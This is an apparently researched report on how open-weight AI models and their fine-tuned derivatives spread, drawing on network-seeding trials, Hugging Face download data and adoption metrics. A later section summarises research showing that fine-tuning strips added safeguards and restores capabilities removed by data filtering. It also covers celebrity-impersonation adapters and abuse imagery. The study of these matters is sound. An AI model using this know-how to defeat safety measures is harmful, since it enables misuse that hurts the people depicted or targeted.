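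With a threshold of one, the order reverses, and two starters on opposite sides of the ring convert it in 13 rounds, compared with 25 for two adjacent starters. So a developer with two releases should spread them out if one recommendation is enough to persuade people, and keep them together if people need more than one. The need for more than one adopting contact resembles an Allee effect, but here a large number of adopters doesn't help unless they share contacts.

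*Can Network Theory-Based Targeting Increase Technology Adoption?* (Beaman, BenYishay and colleagues, 2021) explains thresholds by the time it takes to learn about a new technique, so they need not come from timidity. Spending that time is not worthwhile if one friend's report could not change the decision anyway. In the paper's model, thresholds are higher when people expect less benefit or when each report is less reliable. By that reasoning, trying a free chat model probably has a threshold of one, since a trial takes minutes. Rebuilding a company's product around the model is a bigger commitment, and an engineer might well want to hear from several teams that have done it.

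### Where to start, and with how many

Beaman and colleagues tested these ideas in 200 villages in Malawi using pit planting, in which farmers sow maize in shallow pits that hold water. Almost nobody in the villages practised it, although it raised trained farmers' yields by about 44%. In every village, government advisers trained two farmers, known as seeds, and the researchers varied only how the two were chosen.

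In 50 villages the advisers picked the two seed farmers as they normally would. In the other 150, the researchers used simulations to choose the pair that would spread the technique best, using one of three methods. The first assumed that farmers need two informed contacts, and it usually chose two well-connected people in the same part of the village. The second assumed they need one, and it chose one central farmer and one on the edge. The third also assumed they need two, but it estimated who knew whom from where people lived, and it usually chose two neighbours who were not especially central.

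After three years, at least one farmer other than the seeds had taken up pit planting in 85% of the villages with two central seeds, compared with 73% under each of the other two simulated methods and 54% where the advisers chose the seeds. The gap of about 30 percentage points between villages with two central seeds and those where the advisers chose is statistically significant. The share of farmers who adopted in the third year was about 11% in the first group and 7.5% in the second. That difference could be due to chance, although the gap the year before was significant.

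The trial is good evidence that placement matters, because the researchers assigned villages to methods at random, but it is weaker evidence that thresholds are the reason. Villages with two central seeds did not differ significantly from those with one central and one outlying seed, the comparison that would best separate the two theories. After a year, farmers who knew both seeds were 8.4 percentage points more likely to have heard of pit planting than farmers who knew neither, while knowing just one made almost no difference. For adoption in the second year, the effects were 3.9 points for knowing both and 1.2 for knowing one, too close to distinguish. The researchers' most persuasive evidence is how often adoption failed to start. In their simulations, if one contact were enough, 85% of the adviser-chosen villages would have had some adoption by the second year, but only 42% did. The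 researchers accept that other explanations for the benefit of central seeds are hard to rule out.

Mapping a network to find the best seeds is expensive, and adding a few random seeds may be a cheaper alternative. In *Just a Few Seeds More*, Akbarpour, Malladi and Saberi (2025) analyse the independent cascade model, in which each new adopter gets one chance to persuade each contact. They show that a few more seeds chosen at random reach more people than the original number chosen optimally, unless even the optimal seeds would not spread adoption far. Stanford GSB (2018) gives an example in which seven random seeds do about as well as five optimal ones. This is because most people are only a few steps from the well-connected centre of a network, so with a few extra seeds at least one is likely to start close to it.

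This is the strongest theoretical case for valuing the number of releases over their careful placement, but it depends on one contact being enough for someone to adopt. Beaman and colleagues add that it also requires people to talk often and have plenty of time. They argue that Malawi met both conditions. About 18% of farmers reported discussing pit planting with a given seed each year, and after three years many villages still showed no spread. The most likely reason placement mattered there is therefore that farmers needed more than one contact. But every village in the trial had exactly two seeds, so it can't show whether five farmers picked at random would have done as well as two picked with care.

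In the ring of 100 with a threshold of two, adding more starters eventually makes up for poor placement. The process takes off if any two starters are within four places of each other. The chance of this is 8% with two randomly placed starters, about 60% with five and about 94% with eight. Careful placement needs only two starters, so random placement needs about four times as many, well above the "few" of the simpler case.

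Nobody appears to have run a comparable trial in which researchers give open-weight models to randomly chosen communities. Some of the spread of these models may not depend on personal networks, because a trending list shows the same release to everyone who opens the page. This is closer to the outside influence in Bass's model than to a trained farmer talking to a neighbour.

### Fitting the models to open-weight releases

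Quantitative models of how AI in particular spreads are still rare, as *Toward a new AI winter?* (2026) notes. The most direct attempt to fit one to open-weight releases borrows an equation for citations of scientific papers. Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace*, used it to describe c(t), the number of fine-tuned versions that a base model has gathered t months after its release:

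c(t) = m[e^(λΦ((ln t − μ)/σ)) − 1]

Here m is a scaling constant, set to 1, not the number of potential adopters. Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which rises from 0 to 1. μ is now immediacy, not a quitting rate, and determines how soon the growth comes. Longevity, σ, determines how spread out the growth is over time. Relative fitness, λ, determines the final total, because the count stops at e^λ − 1 once Φ reaches 1. A base model with λ = 5 would end up with 147 fine-tuned versions, and one with λ = 7 with about 1,100.

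The study's most useful finding, which does not depend on the equation, is that 52 of 4,121 base models (1.26%) accounted for 80% of all fine-tuned versions. Downloads were even more concentrated, with 249 of 714,018 models (0.035%) receiving 80% of them. Averages are therefore a poor guide to a typical release, and ten more releases may add almost no adoption unless one of them joins the small group at the top. Imitation and large differences in quality would each produce this kind of concentration, and the two can't be distinguished from these counts.

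The fitted values are hard to believe. Bhandari and colleagues list parameters for the 50 models with the most fine-tuned versions, but report that the fit failed for ten of them, including Llama 3.1 8B. For the small model Qwen1.5-0.5B, they give a λ of 21.2, which implies an eventual total of about 1.7 billion fine-tuned versions. For OpenAI's speech-recognition model whisper-large-v3, they give a λ of 528,070, which implies a total with more than 229,000 digits.

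Extreme ceilings can arise when a curve is still climbing, because many combinations of λ, μ and σ fit the early part equally well but level off at different heights. The listed parameters can also give implausible results in the short term. For the small Qwen model, with time in months as the paper specifies, the formula gives about 6.4 million fine-tuned versions after one year, twice the number of public models of every kind on the Hub in December 2026. Bhandari and colleagues say that the curves follow the data well for most models, so the table and the formula probably use different units. Either way, the listed parameters are no basis for ranking models.

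They also applied the equation to downloads. From 20 days of data on DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek published in January 2025, they forecast 1.3 billion downloads within 75 days of release. Lambert and Brand had recorded 24.8 million by 23 May 2026, sixteen months after release. The forecast was about 52 times that count, even though the count covered an extra year. The forecast was also nearly four times the 339 million downloads that Lambert and Brand had recorded by March 2025 for all the language models they track.

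Differences in counting cannot explain a gap that large. Bhandari and colleagues recorded the download totals the Hub displayed each day. Lambert and Brand removed unusual spikes from much of their data from before July 2025, and R1's launch may have been such a spike, but the filter would have had to discard 98% of R1's downloads to reconcile the figures. Their count for R1 also excludes related models with their own pages. Adding the May 2025 update and the two smaller R1 models on their lists of top downloads gives about 63 million downloads, only a twentieth of the forecast.

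A newer test is more careful but covers only the first days of attention. *Cold-Start Forecasting of New Product Life-Cycles via Conditional Diffusion Models* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses data on twelve well-known language models from the Hub's trending list, covering 24 periods in which a model stayed on the list for at least ten days. It tests how well five forecasting methods can use the first five days of each period to predict the number of new likes (clicks of approval on the model's page) on each of the next five days.

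The Bass model came last, with an average error of 0.58 on a logarithmic scale, so a typical forecast was wrong by a factor of about 1.8. The best method, a machine-learning system that Zhou and colleagues designed, had an error of 0.38, or a factor of about 1.5. It used the histories of similar releases, and its error rose by 13% without them. The Bass model also came last when Zhou and colleagues forecast weekly sales of 86 Intel processors, so its difficulty with short, noisy histories is not limited to AI. Neither result is much evidence about whether p, q and m describe adoption over a longer period.

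Their system also forecast fewer likes for gated models, which users can download only after accepting terms. That would matter to a developer who hopes to slow a model's spread without withholding it. However, all five gated models in the sample came from Meta or Google, and all seven ungated ones came from other developers, so the data cannot separate the effect of gating from that of the developer.

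Longer records suggest that no single curve will fit every release. Lambert and Brand list cumulative downloads at fixed intervals after release, and subtracting each figure from the next gives the approximate number of downloads per day in between:

| Model | Days 1–7 | Days 8–14 | Days 15–30 | Days 31–60 | Days 61–90 | Days 91–180 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek OCR | 43,000 | 143,000 | 188,000 | 170,000 | 113,000 | 96,000 |
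| GPT-OSS 120B | 61,000 | 51,000 | 120,000 | 127,000 | 127,000 | 124,000 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 14,000 | 52,000 | 59,000 | 140,000 | 160,000 | not listed |
| MiniMax M2.1 | 13,000 | 15,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 2,000 | not listed |

Downloads of DeepSeek OCR, which reads text from images, rise and fall roughly as Bass's equation predicts, peaking in the first month or so. Downloads of MiniMax M2.1 mostly stop after two weeks. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B is downloaded at almost the same rate from the third week to the sixth month. An adoption model that counts only first purchases cannot produce a steady rate for long, because it would run out of new buyers, so repeat downloads are the likelier explanation. Norton and Bass allowed for repeat purchases, and under that assumption a steady rate means a stable body of users, but it could equally mean a stable number of servers that fetch the same file every time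 they restart.

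## Do developers who release more models, in more sizes, gain more lasting adoption?

Alibaba publishes Qwen models often and in almost every size. DeepSeek became known for a few very large models, and OpenAI's recent open-weight adoption comes mainly from two models, GPT-OSS 20B and GPT-OSS 120B. The ATOM Report has the most detailed record of each strategy's results.

Lambert and Brand track about 1,500 language models released after ChatGPT. They exclude image generators and the small text-search models that account for a large share of the Hub's overall totals. Hugging Face supplied monthly downloads for the leading developers from November 2023 to July 2025, and Lambert and Brand have recorded the totals daily since then. They count a derivative only if its label names one of the tracked models, it has more than five downloads, and it is not a repackaged copy. As evidence of actual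 use, they rely on OpenRouter's monthly list of the ten most used open models.

### Alibaba, DeepSeek and OpenAI

Qwen models had 942.1 million downloads by March 2026, about twice Llama's 476.0 million. Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. Alibaba released Qwen3.5 that month, so 69% may be a temporary high, but the share had been 40% or more since May 2025.

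A few of Alibaba's releases accounted for much of its downloads. Six small models from the 66-model Qwen3 family had 32.9 million downloads in February 2026, compared with 32.8 million for Z.ai (the Chinese developer of the GLM models), MiniMax, Mistral, Moonshot, NVIDIA and OpenAI combined. Extra releases may therefore help mainly by giving a developer more chances to produce one of the few very popular models.

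Small models also get more downloads, whoever publishes them. Models below 10 billion parameters account for about three quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand track, and a developer who covers every size will have some of these models. It is fairer to compare models of similar size. The table shows the most downloaded model in each of Lambert and Brand's size classes on 23 May 2026, and how many of the top ten in that class are Alibaba's.

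| Parameters | Most downloaded model | Downloads | Alibaba's places in top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 billion | Qwen3-0.6B | 108 million | 4 |
| 1–5 billion | Qwen3-VL-2B | 206.8 million | 7 |
| 7–9 billion | Llama 3.1 8B | 152.4 million | 4 |
| 10–50 billion | GPT-OSS 20B | 68.3 million | 4 |
| 50–100 billion | Llama 3.1 70B | 21.6 million | 3 |
| 100–250 billion | GPT-OSS 120B | 37.8 million | 4 |
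| Over 250 billion | DeepSeek-R1 | 24.8 million | 1 |

Alibaba has 27 of the 70 places and at least one in every size class, but it leads only in the two smallest. OpenAI leads in two classes with a single model in each. Releasing models in every size seems to make a developer a common choice across sizes, but not necessarily the most popular one at any given size.

DeepSeek's models account for 47% of downloads of models with more than 250 billion parameters. On OpenRouter, its V3 and R1 models handled up to 75.6% of open-model tokens in June 2025 and still handled 31.1% in January 2026. DeepSeek has far fewer derivatives than this use would suggest, probably because retraining a model with 671 billion parameters requires expensive equipment, whereas anyone with an account can rent access to one.

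DeepSeek's smaller models are also widely downloaded. Models above 70 billion parameters made up only 55% of its downloads in the first seven months of 2026, according to the Hugging Face data in 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026). One of its smaller models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, had 24.7 million downloads by May, about as many as R1 itself. DeepSeek made it by training one of Alibaba's Qwen models on R1's answers, so part of DeepSeek's success depends on Alibaba having published a model of a convenient size.

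Leadership in hosted use changes quickly. Tomasz Tunguz, an investor who follows OpenRouter's figures, writes that MiniMax and Kimi models overtook DeepSeek, the early leader, in late 2025 and early 2026, and that launches from Xiaomi, Alibaba and Tencent followed. Customers of such a service can switch models by changing a line of code, so a large share of tokens in one month is weak evidence of a large share the next year.

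OpenAI's record is the clearest evidence that a developer does not need many releases. By the end of 2025, its two GPT-OSS models had about as many monthly downloads as all of DeepSeek's models, or all of Mistral's, according to *8 plots that explain the state of open models* in Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects. By 23 May 2026, the pair had been downloaded 106.1 million times. But OpenAI was already the most famous company in the field, and its announcements reach people who have never heard of most developers on the Hub. An unknown company that published two equally good models might not attract as many downloads.

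### Many releases with a small share

Several developers have published a great deal without gaining much of the market. Ai2, an American non-profit institute, releases more new artifacts each year than any other organisation covered by the Hugging Face figures it cites (Ai2, 2026). Lambert and Brand counted 14.8 million downloads of its language models between August 2025 and late March 2026, when Qwen was getting more than that in an average week. Ai2's artifacts include training data and unfinished versions of models, which it publishes so that other researchers can study how training works. Few of these artifacts could have attracted many users.

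The chipmakers NVIDIA and AMD each published more than 200 model repositories in the first seven months of 2026, more than anyone else. Many were models adapted to the company's own hardware. AMD uploaded many conversions of very large models but no original base model of that size. NVIDIA has done better, with 30.7 million downloads from August 2025 to March 2026, the most among the newer American developers but still a small fraction of Qwen's total.

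Baidu is a closer parallel to Alibaba, since it is also a large Chinese technology company with its own family of language models. According to Hugging Face, it went from no releases on the Hub to more than 100 in 2025. No Baidu model appears in any of Lambert and Brand's top tens. Those lists rank lifetime downloads and so favour older models, but GPT-OSS also came out in 2025 and tops two of them. Releasing many models is clearly not enough by itself to gain wide adoption. The figures don't show whether Baidu would have had even fewer users if it had published less.

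### The Relative Adoption Metric

A model with 1.5 billion parameters routinely gets 10 to 50 times as many downloads as one with 400 billion, because it is cheaper to run and programmers load it more often in automated tests. Lambert and Brand therefore devised the Relative Adoption Metric (RAM), which compares a model with others of similar size at the same age:

RAM(m, t) = D(m, t) / C₁₀(b, t)

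Here D is the number of downloads that model m has accumulated t days after release, and b is its size class. Lambert and Brand set the benchmark C₁₀ at the tenth-highest download count at that age among 20 popular models in the class, so a model level with tenth place scores 1. They avoid an average because one very popular model can distort it. After 60 days, for example, Qwen 3.5 4B had 6.3 million downloads and GPT-OSS 120B had 6.5 million, but their scores were 4.09 and 13.68, because downloads on that scale are much rarer for large models.

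An earlier version, which Lambert (2026) published in January in *Relative Adoption Metric (RAM)*, used the median of the top ten as the benchmark. The median is harder to reach than tenth place, so scores from the two versions are not comparable.

The table lists the later version's scores for four models in the 100–250 billion parameter class. Dividing each model's downloads by its score gives the benchmark in the top row.

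| | 7 days | 14 days | 30 days | 60 days | 90 days | 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark (downloads) | 22,000 | 77,000 | 206,000 | 475,000 | 475,000 | 1,060,000 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 19.19 | 10.18 | 13.09 | 13.68 | 21.68 | 20.31 |
| Nemotron Super 120B (NVIDIA) | 16.96 | 19.38 | 14.94 | 10.96 | not listed | not listed |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 7.38 | 4.92 | 7.27 | 6.71 | not listed | not listed |
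| MiniMax M2.1 | 4.16 | 2.52 | 1.19 | 0.68 | 0.78 | not listed |

GPT-OSS 120B and MiniMax M2.1 both started well above the benchmark, but only GPT-OSS stayed there. Between days 90 and 180, GPT-OSS gained 11.2 million downloads while the benchmark rose by about 585,000, a ratio of 19 for that period alone. Its high score therefore reflects continued interest as well as early downloads. Because D is cumulative, a strong launch alone could keep a score high for months after people lost interest.

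MiniMax M2.1's low score is harder to interpret. People may have used the model mainly through hosting services, which download counts largely miss. For example, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash went from nothing to 27.2% of OpenRouter's open-model tokens within about a month of its release in December 2025, without a matching rise in downloads. MiniMax had also published a successor, M2.5, by April 2026, and some M2.1 users presumably moved to it. Frequent releases tend to shorten each model's life, so RAM can understate a developer's success. However, M2.5 came too late to explain why M2.1's downloads had dropped sharply by its third week.

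Another weakness of the scores is that the benchmark in the table does not change between days 60 and 90, although people were still downloading the models. Not every candidate has a long enough history, so the tenth-highest count can fall from one age to the next. When it does, Lambert and Brand carry the earlier figure forward. This rule accounts for MiniMax's apparent recovery from 0.68 to 0.78 and part of GPT-OSS's jump from 13.68 to 21.68.

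The benchmark also changes as the market grows. GLM-5 scored 5.93 at seven days with 362,000 downloads. In September 2026 its successor, GLM-5.3, scored 3.39 with about 410,000 downloads, according to Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*. If both models belong to the same size class, the seven-day benchmark had roughly doubled in a few months.

Even 90 days can be too short to judge a model's adoption. DeepSeek V3.2 had 648,000 downloads and a score of 0.59 at that age, and Lambert and Brand describe it as underperforming. But they also report 16 million downloads by 23 May 2026, about 25 times as many. Either many users adopted the model late or an automated system began requesting it repeatedly. By the same standard, it is too early to judge Mistral's Large 4 and Amazon's Ergo, which came out in October and December 2026.

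### Quality

Interconnects argued at the start of 2026 that people chose Chinese open models primarily because they were the most capable. By April, Lambert was giving more weight to convenience in Interconnects' *Gemma 4 and what makes an open model succeed*. He predicted that the success of Google's Gemma 4 would depend entirely on its ease of use, and that a 5–10% difference on benchmarks would not matter.

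The timing of Qwen's rise favours the later view. Lambert and Brand trace its growth in derivatives to Qwen2.5, released in September 2024. Chinese models did not overtake American ones until that December, when DeepSeek V3 put them ahead on Arena, a site where people compare answers without knowing which model wrote them. So developers were turning to Qwen before China had the best open model, and that model came from DeepSeek. GPT-OSS 120B also became far more popular than MiniMax M2.1, although it had scored slightly below M2.1's predecessor, M2, on a widely used index of benchmark results.

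Model quality could still explain Alibaba's adoption. Most people cannot run the best model overall, so they look for the best one that fits their equipment. Alibaba may have had the best small models for much of this period, which overall rankings would not show.

### Hardware and licences

At four bits per weight, GPT-OSS 120B takes up about 60 gigabytes and MiniMax M2.1, with 229 billion parameters, about 115. A data-centre card with 80 gigabytes of memory, a common size, can hold GPT-OSS 120B but not M2.1. The three models in the table with about 120 billion parameters all scored above 6 after 60 days, while M2.1 scored 0.68. This comparison includes only one larger model, but it suggests that RAM's size classes may be too wide to remove the effect of hardware.

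Hardware is more a reason why Alibaba's release pattern would work than a rival explanation. Models for phones, laptops and servers reach different users, so together they raise the ceiling on adoption (m in the Bass model).

A convenient size does not guarantee success either. In August 2026, Meta announced Muse Glimmer and NVIDIA announced Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, both models of about 30 billion parameters meant for local use. By the end of November, Muse Glimmer had 1.25 million downloads and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning had 2.44 million, according to 凤凰网. Qwen 3.5 35B, a slightly larger model, had 12.7 million within 60 days of its release in February 2026.

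Muse Glimmer also has an Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use, modification and redistribution. The AI Wire reports that Hugging Face attributes Qwen's lead partly to Apache licensing, regular releases and coverage of many sizes. Among models above 20 billion parameters published in 2026, 81% of Chinese models and 29% of American models had an Apache licence or the similarly permissive MIT licence. A company whose lawyers must approve a custom licence will probably take longer to adopt a model. But DeepSeek and Z.ai have used the MIT licence for some of their largest models and remain far behind Qwen, so a permissive licence explains little of the difference between Chinese developers.

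RedMonk's *How to Think About Open Weight Models* notes that Moonshot gave Kimi K3, published in July 2026, a more restrictive licence than K2's. K3 also has 2.8 trillion parameters, too many for nearly anyone to run at home. Even so, Hugging Face's *AI Trends 2026-07* (2026) listed it with 2.45 million downloads in August, while Kimi K2.5 had 1.4 million after its first 30 days. The stricter licence evidently did not prevent a strong start, though it may matter more when companies decide whether to build products on K3.

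### Language and automated downloads

Interconnects' review of 2025, as quoted by Dataconomy, called Qwen the preferred choice for many problems, "especially in terms of multilinguality". This is an informed opinion, not a measurement. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) reports that Alibaba also promotes Qwen through its cloud service in Southeast Asia and Africa. Qwen's popularity in those markets could come from the languages it supports, Alibaba's sales staff, or both.

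Automated requests probably account for some of Qwen's lead in downloads, but not all of it. In the first seven months of 2026, Hugging Face counted 2.045 billion downloads for Qwen, 4.9 times Google's 418 million and 9 times Meta's 227 million. Counts of derivative models are less exposed to automated traffic. Qwen has 1.8 times as many derivatives as Google and 2.6 times as many as Meta, according to Hugging Face totals quoted by Constellation Research. These leads are smaller partly because the derivative totals include older models from years when Google and Meta were stronger. But Qwen is ahead on both measures, and its models also lead in the GGUF format, with about 39.6 million downloads a month, nearly twice as many as Gemma.

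### The advantage of being familiar

The more people use a model family, the more tools and guides they write for it, which attracts more users. Interconnects notes that researchers have designed many training methods and datasets around Qwen, and that engineers across the industry have grown comfortable with it. A new family lacks this support, however good its models are. Even Alibaba, which develops Qwen, loses some of the benefit when it changes a model's internal design. Six weeks after its release, Qwen 3.5 was only beginning to work well with common open-source training tools.

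If familiarity is the main reason for Qwen's lead, Alibaba's early releases mattered more than its recent ones, and a competitor that copied its release schedule today would gain much less than Alibaba did. This would help explain Baidu's results, though Baidu's models may simply have been less useful.

The rate of new Qwen derivatives fits this account. It held steady at about 180 to 210 a day through the first seven months of 2026, and Hugging Face concluded that launches alone were not driving adoption. The total number of derivatives passed 170,000 by the end of November, which implies at least 150 a day since the summer. During those later months, Qwen3.8-27B gained likes faster than any previous model on the Hub, with no obvious effect on the number of derivatives.

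The steady flow of derivatives is consistent with Qwen having become established among people who build on models. But Alibaba kept publishing models throughout, so the flow might not continue without new releases. Llama is a closer test of whether derivatives continue without them, because Meta released few open models in the year to March 2026.

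## What happens when many small fine-tuned versions are released into new communities?

People other than the base model's developer make most derivatives. Some appeal to only a few hundred people, such as fans who want pictures of one comic-book character. Thousands of these small releases might spread a capability to communities that the base model never reached and keep it in use there. Or communities might make them because they already want the capability.

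### How a small release reaches new users

A fine-tuned version or compressed copy can open a model to people whose language or hardware had kept them from using it. Other people need an easier interface. Programs such as Stable Diffusion WebUI and ComfyUI added a graphical interface to Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from written descriptions, which Stability AI and its partners published in August 2022. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) reports that these programs let people without advanced technical skills customise the model as well as run it. Other small releases add a specialised skill, such as drawing in an ink-painting style.

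Compressing a model or giving it a new interface adds nothing to what it can do, but it is harder to tell whether further training adds new capabilities.

### Adding an ability or making it usable

Fine-tuning adds an ability if no prompt could have got the base model to do the task. If the base model could already do the task, but only unreliably or for someone skilled at writing prompts, fine-tuning makes the existing ability easier to use. That ability spread when the developer published the base model, and the fine-tuned version only changed who could use it.

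*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier research finding that fine-tuning rarely changes a model's underlying capabilities and usually puts a thin "wrapper" over them. The researchers tested how hard it is to teach a model a subject that was left out of its training data. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, after filtering out documents about potentially dangerous biology. The filtered models did as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated tasks, and they resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens about the missing subject. Safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within several hundred steps.

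When a few hundred training steps are enough to change what a model does, they are probably exposing something it had already learned. Three hundred million tokens is a lot of text to collect on one specialised subject, but only about 0.05% of what these models originally trained on.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence on filtering training data. The effects seem to last when developers remove an entire field of science or engineering, but not when they remove a niche topic or a simple tendency such as toxic language. Small fine-tuned releases can therefore readily supply a tone, a narrow topic or a willingness to answer (as in models with their safeguards removed), but are less likely to supply a whole technical field.

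Fine-tuning can restore capabilities weakened by filtering pretraining data. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) withheld one broad category of proteins from the pretraining data of models of several sizes. This made the models worse at tasks involving those proteins, and the largest model lost the most. Fine-tuning on the withheld data restored nearly all of the lost performance at modest cost, although the cost rose with model size. These are specialised models, much smaller than leading chatbots, but Maiwald and colleagues estimate that someone with a suitable dataset could also cheaply undo the filtering in *Deep Ignorance*.

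*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) is more optimistic, arguing that a developer could put filtered material back fairly efficiently, while doing so would still be quite expensive for an adversary. Access to data probably explains part of the difference, since the developer still has the removed material and an outsider has to assemble a substitute.

Developers may also be able to make missing knowledge harder to restore through fine-tuning. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) suppressed medical knowledge during training instead of only leaving it out. A one-billion-parameter model then needed more than 20 times as much fine-tuning text to catch up with an unfiltered model as it did after filtering alone.

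However, O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use information about the missing subject when the prompt contained it, as it would if the model had a search tool. A new interface can therefore supply knowledge that the weights lack.

### Family trees

In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) mapped how 1.86 million models on the Hub descend from one another. They downloaded the labels on every model's page, and the longer descriptions where these existed. If a model's labels named a base model, they recorded that base model as its parent. These links form family trees, each with a base model at its root, except that a merged model can have several parents. The trees omit unlabelled derivatives, and different sizes of the same model count as separate families.

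One tree, that of IBM's language model Granite 3.1, contains 147 models across five generations. Granite has 18 children, 13 of them quantised copies and five fine-tuned versions. Only two of the 18, both fine-tuned, have children of their own. The remaining 128 models must all descend from those two, so outsiders made nearly nine in ten of Granite's derivatives by building on somebody else's version of it. The 13 quantised copies have no children, though they may have had many users.

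Laufer and colleagues also measured whether each family looks more like a broadcast, in which everyone copies the original, or a chain, in which people copy one another's copies. Their measure, structural virality, is the average number of steps between two members of a family. A base model with 100 children and no grandchildren scores just under 2, while the same 101 models in a single line of descent would score 34. Many families scored low, so broadcasting is common. But many models also branched considerably, and some were nearly 40 generations from their base.

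Chains are closer to establishment, because the derivatives have become sources themselves. But a long chain doesn't have to involve many people. One developer could produce 40 generations by uploading 40 successive versions of the same model, each labelled as the child of the last.

The ten largest families grew along S-shaped curves, as Bass's model predicts when imitation is stronger than outside influence. The curves are only weak evidence that people copied one another, because any burst of interest that builds and then fades produces an S-shaped running total, even if it fades because a newer base model came out.

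Laufer and colleagues found, surprisingly, that models fine-tuned from the same parent resembled each other more than they resembled the parent. Random, independent changes would produce the opposite pattern. If each child changed a random 10% of its parent's traits, it would differ from its parent in 10% of traits and from a sibling in about 19%. The children must therefore be changing in similar directions.

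The traits that Laufer and colleagues compared are labels on a model's page, such as its licence, language and task, not its weights or behaviour. They suggest that pressure from users and markets pushes derivatives in the same direction. A more mundane explanation is that the same software fills in the labels. About 30% of derivatives have descriptions containing a phrase such as "automatically generated". The comparison also leaves out adapters, the most common kind of small release in image generation.

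Base models with large families tend to list many languages in their labels, while their fine-tuned versions list one or a few, most often English. Among models that list any language, more than 75% list English and 4.4% list Chinese, the second most common. The labels therefore do not suggest that small releases generally carry models into more languages. However, a Vietnamese version of a model that lists 20 languages would count as narrower than its parent, even if it were the first version that Vietnamese speakers found useful.

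### From a few large developers to many small ones

Longpre and colleagues traced who benefited from this activity, using the Hub's weekly records of 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models from June 2020 to August 2025. Until late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together accounted for 40–60% of downloads. Then Stable Diffusion came out, and models of its type went from under 1% of downloads to 20% within about a year. The table breaks down downloads of the most popular models by type of publisher.

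| Publisher | To 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 69.2% | 44.9% | 41.7% | 37.0% |
| Individual users | 16.5% | 34.0% | 39.6% | 38.7% |
| Online communities | 0.0% | 7.9% | 3.8% | 9.6% |

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of every competitor's squared market share. A market split equally between two developers has an index of 0.5, and one split equally among ten has an index of 0.1. On this measure and others, concentration fell after Stable Diffusion's release, then began to rise again in 2025 as DeepSeek and Qwen gained users.

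Longpre and colleagues credit Stable Diffusion with starting the shift towards small developers. The large change between 2022 and 2023 fits that account, but concentration among developers fell fastest in early 2024, after Llama and Mistral's models had also come out. A second difficulty is that the share held by developers outside the top 20 still rose from about 20% to more than half when Longpre and colleagues credited each derivative's downloads to the developer of its base model. Properly labelled adapters can't explain that rise, because their downloads would have been credited to Stability AI and other base-model developers. Missing labels might explain it, or many small developers may have published popular models of their own.

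In these records, small releases have their clearest effect on format. Three groups that mainly repackage other people's models (lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community) received more than 22% of downloads of models created in the year to August 2025. lmstudio-community alone received 16.4%, more than DeepSeek and Qwen combined. A base model's developer may therefore depend on a few volunteers and toolmakers to reach people with ordinary computers.

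### Image adapters in art, pornography and impersonation

Wagner and Cetinic say that online groups with mainly artistic interests made the first open image generators. Other uses followed Stable Diffusion's release almost at once. Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) report in *Monet* that by October 2022 the Hub had fine-tuned versions for cartoon characters and sexual fetishes. Civitai, a site for sharing image models, opened in November, and within the month someone had uploaded a model for imitating a celebrity.

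By January 2025 Civitai held about 231,000 models. Roughly 94% were adapters, half had the tag "character", and a third "anime". The most downloaded adapter, EasyNegative, helps users avoid common flaws in their pictures, so it makes an existing ability easier to use. Others in the top 30 provide art styles or pornographic content. The share of images posted to Civitai that Wagner and Cetinic class as not safe for work rose from 41% to 80% over two years.

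Captioning tools spread one community's vocabulary to others. Training an adapter requires a caption for every picture, and most people let a program write them. Many of these programs were trained on Danbooru, an anime picture site whose tags include many sexual terms. Wagner and Cetinic could identify the captioning program for about 11,000 of the 40,000 most downloaded models, and more than 70% of those matched Danbooru's vocabulary. 42.6% of the models that imitate real people also matched it, even though those people have nothing to do with anime.

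*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), from the Oxford Internet Institute, provides the main count of impersonation models. It found 34,439 models on Civitai tagged "Celebrity", with 14,908,183 downloads in total. About 80% were adapters. The targets included people with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers, and 96% of the impersonation models in a more detailed sample targeted women. Many had tags or descriptions hinting at sexual use, which Civitai's rules prohibited for real people.

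These downloads were spread unusually widely across models. The 100 most popular celebrity models, about 0.3% of the models, received less than 10% of the downloads. On the Hub, by contrast, Bhandari and colleagues found that a tiny fraction of models receives most of the downloads. The likely reason is that one general chat model can replace another, but a model of one actress is no use to someone who wants pictures of a different one. Each release therefore serves a demand that the others cannot, so the number of releases does matter here.

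Each of these adapters also adds an ability in a narrow sense. No prompt will make a base model draw an accurate likeness of someone who was not in its training data, but an adapter trained on a small set of photographs can. For most other prohibited content, the base models already had much of the ability. Wang and colleagues compared 170 fine-tuned image models with 18 of their base models, using an AI judge to score how harmful the pictures were from 1 to 5. The base models averaged 3.07, and the fine-tuned models averaged 3.42 on the kind of content they were meant for. The base models' average covers every kind of content, so the comparison is inexact, but it suggests that fine-tuning mostly improved abilities the base models already had.

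The harm can be severe even when the technical change is small. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

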